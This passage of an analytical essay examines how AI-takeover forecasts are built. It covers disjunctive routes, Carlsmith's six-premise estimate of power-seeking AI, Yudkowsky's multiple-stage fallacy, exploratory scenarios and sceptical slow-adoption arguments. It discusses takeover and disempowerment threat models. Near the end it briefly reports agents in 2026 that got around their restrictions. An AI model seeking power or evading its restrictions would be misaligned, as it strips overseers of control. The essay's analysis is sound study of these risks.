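Doubting that AI systems will scheme is therefore no objection to gradual disempowerment, but doubting that people would let themselves lose control of their institutions is an objection to both. Jedlička (2026) raises an objection of the second kind in *Why do we need social singularity?* He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes the risk worse, and that they show a society moving toward catastrophe without serious opposition. Yet people respond to what they think is coming, and workers who expect to lose their livelihoods may organize long before they do.

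In Goodman's terms, public passivity is not cotenable with mass unemployment. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate part of this objection by arguing that pressure in one area undermines resistance in another, and that automated security forces could make protest ineffective. But protest would probably begin before those forces existed. Still, Jedlička's mechanisms do not show that opposition would succeed. He describes how the Manhattan Project's success led governments to spend more on military science, and fear of a rival's AI could similarly speed up AI adoption.

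A shared assumption can lower the chance that at least one route to disempowerment is completed, even if each route's own chance stays the same. Suppose there are three routes, each with a 20 percent chance of being completed. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is completed is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. Now suppose that all three require people to be unable to reverse decisions, and that there is a 40 percent chance of this. If people can't reverse decisions, each route has a 50 percent chance, independently of the others. If they can, none of the routes can be completed. Each route still has a 20 percent chance overall, but the chance of at least one is now 0.4 × (1 − 0.5³), or 35 percent.

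| | Independent routes | Routes that share an assumption |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three is completed | 49% | 35% |
| The same, after a critic rules out one route for a reason specific to it | 36% | 30% |
| The same for all three, after a critic lowers the shared assumption from 40% to 10% | Does not apply | 9% |

So Soares is right that refuting one story may change little, but an objection to an assumption the stories share can change a great deal. It also matters why a story fails. If we learn only that one of the three linked routes was not completed, the probability of the shared assumption falls from 40 to 25 percent, and the probability that at least one of the other two is completed falls from 30 to 19 percent.

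*Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists five kinds of catastrophe, including takeover by misaligned AI, human misuse of obedient AI, and the gradual accumulation of harms. It holds that the five rest on substantially different assumptions, so rejecting one gives little reason to reject the others. It adds that some may even be negatively related. For instance, misuse may be more likely if AI turns out to be easy to control. This is a reasonable point about catastrophe in general, but misuse by humans is not a takeover by AI, and adding its probability would not support a forecast of AI takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise warns against reducing different routes to a single equation merely because they can interact.

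*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains how adding up routes can also exaggerate the total. Suppose ten mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 2 percent. Someone who estimates each at 5 percent, an error that is hard to notice, will put the total at 50 percent instead of 20.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's argument is less detailed than a scenario but more explicit than an appeal to many routes to takeover. It concerns AI systems that make plans in pursuit of goals, understand how power would help them, and outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or military strategy. He gave each premise a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

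| By 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build ones that will not seek power against our wishes than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of them do seek power, causing over $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
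| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product of the premises' probabilities is about 5 percent. Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent in May 2022, a year after he first made the report public. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent.

The premises don't specify who builds the systems, which country leads, or whether one AI wins or many do, so each is easier to satisfy than the corresponding link in *AI 2027*. Carlsmith also allows for human responses to change. He puts the fourth premise at 65 percent rather than higher partly because he expects earlier, smaller failures to serve as warnings, and for the fifth he considers whether governments would act after a trillion dollars of damage. His principle for the fourth premise is that the least careful developers will use risky systems and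 pressure everyone else to follow. A reader who disagrees with one of his probabilities can change it and see how much the overall estimate changes.

Yudkowsky distrusts arguments of this form. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to win the Republican nomination and gave each a probability of 50 percent, which made the nomination about 2 percent likely. By the time Trump had passed four of them, Silver's figures implied a 25 percent chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74 percent. Yudkowsky, in *The multiple stage fallacy*, blames three errors for such results:

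- People estimate a later stage without really imagining a world in which the earlier ones have happened.
- They overlook other ways of reaching the outcome.
- They avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1, so that adding stages drives the product down.

The last error can be large. If six premises should each be assigned a probability of 90 percent, the conclusion has a probability of 53 percent. Someone who cautiously assigns each one 80 percent will get 26 percent.

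Multiplying conditional probabilities is correct, so the criticism can only be that people estimate them badly. Yudkowsky had criticized Jeff Kaufman's estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them). Kaufman replied that his figures were conditional and that he knew of no likely alternative routes. He wanted to see more examples of the method's results before calling it a fallacy. That seems fair, since one surprising election cannot show that the method is usually wrong. But Silver's case does show how hard it is to imagine being surprised four times and then revise one's opinion of the candidate enough.

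Carlsmith knew of the objection and agreed that his figure is a lower bound, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises were false. The figure also leaves out catastrophes that do not involve power-seeking, so gradual disempowerment would have to be added separately. To check whether the number of premises had biased him, he rewrote the argument with three, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent, and again got about 5 percent. He admitted that this was a weak check, because he had grown used to the six-premise version and was trying to keep his numbers consistent. Giving the two versions to different people would be a better check.

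The bias can also make human survival look too unlikely. Soares thinks humanity has to get many things right to survive. Anyone who lists these as stages and multiplies a moderate probability for each will get a very low probability of survival, through the same faulty reasoning that made Trump's nomination look unlikely.

### Scenarios as exploration

A writer who distrusts all these numbers can stop claiming that a takeover is probable and say instead that her scenario is meant to widen readers' view of what could happen. Steven Weber defended this use of imagined histories and futures in "Counterfactuals, Past and Future", his chapter in Tetlock and Belkin's volume. Lebow would also relax the standards for counterfactuals meant to make people think.

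The essay *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) asks readers to imagine that the arrival of advanced AI has gone very badly, then looks for scenarios that could have led there. This is a good way to find overlooked weaknesses. But the essay starts from the bad outcome, so the ease of finding paths to it is no evidence of how likely it is.

Someone who writes a scenario to explore the future does not have to show that it is probable, but does have to show that its parts could occur together. In *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview about thinking about the future, Peter Scoblic criticizes scenario planners who treat the future as though nothing could be known about it. A scenario in which AI research accelerates while defensive AI stays as weak as before may lead officials to prepare for a situation that will not arise.

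Exploration can also distort forecasts. Scenario consultants say that their exercises reduce overconfidence. *Mind Wide Open* describes Philip Tetlock's test of this claim, in which experts who worked through detailed scenarios judged so many of them likely enough that the probabilities added up to more than 1. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters. *Dark Speculation* (2025) proposes combining speculation about AI catastrophes with attempts to quantify them, which would at least reveal when the probabilities add up to more than 1. Anyone who presents a scenario as exploration and later cites it as a reason to expect a takeover still needs to state the connecting principles.

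### What a sceptical forecast holds fixed

People who expect no takeover also make a conditional forecast, and they seldom write out its parts either. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) offer one of the clearest principles these forecasters could use, which is that the speed of human and organizational change, more than progress in AI itself, will limit how fast society is transformed. The three hold this view even though they expect AI to keep improving quickly and consider it transformative.

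Their example is medicine. AI may well speed up the discovery of drugs, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and the need to check for harm. An argument from this principle holds several things fixed:

- AI affects society mainly through people and organizations that choose to use it.
- Regulators and professions keep their power to delay that use.
- AI does not make organizations themselves change much faster.

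History supports the principle. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They pointed out that factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electricity, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They also described a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospital use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so the developer had in effect relied on a fact that would not yet be available when the prediction was needed. Failures like this give hospitals a good reason to adopt such tools slowly.

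Kapoor and colleagues also have newer evidence, from tests in which AI agents tried to carry out open-ended research. Expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between tasks like this and tasks whose results are easy to check, where progress has been rapid. If the gap persists, it weakens the claim that AI research will soon speed itself up. The evidence concerns what AI can do, not how quickly people adopt it, so it doesn't support the principle about organizations. The team plans to repeat the tests with better models.

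The main weakness of the historical evidence is that every earlier technology depended on people to reorganize their work around it, as electric motors depended on people to redesign factories. The slow pace may be due to that dependence. If AI can do much of the reorganizing, the third condition is not cotenable with the rapid progress that Kapoor and colleagues themselves expect. Kulveit and colleagues add that the economy can change even if slow organizations do not, because faster competitors can replace them. Replacement would remove some of the longest delays but not all of them, because new firms still need customers, permits and buildings.

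The first condition fails for some of the events that matter most in a takeover. In *AI 2027*, the crucial changes take place inside one company that adopts each new model immediately, so hospitals and courts could take decades to adopt AI without slowing Agent-4. The agents that got around their restrictions in 2026 likewise did things no organization had chosen to adopt, and an AI system can break into an institution that has refused to use it.

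Kapoor and colleagues treat the second condition as changeable. They want to speed up drug testing and reform the institutions that slow things down, where doing so would bring benefits. Because such reforms might also leave less time to notice harm, they propose making society more resilient, which they call the most neglected defense against the risks of AI. A forecast of safety that depends on resilience assumes that people will build it.

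Even if the principle is right, it implies only that change will be slow, not that humans will stay in control. Gradual disempowerment could still happen through a series of cautious adoptions. To conclude that the outcome will be safe, a sceptic also needs the principle that institutions use the extra time to correct their mistakes. Carlsmith gives examples for and against this second principle. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and were approaching a consensus on climate change in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. But fewer countries have nuclear weapons than he would have predicted in 1950, and scientists have largely refrained from cloning humans.

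The principle about organizations can at least be tested. For many kinds of work, researchers could record when AI first became able to do the work reliably and when most organizations let it. If the delay between the two stays about the same as AI improves, the comparison with electricity will look sound. If the delay shrinks from one generation of models to the next, sceptics can no longer assume that institutions will determine how fast AI is adopted.
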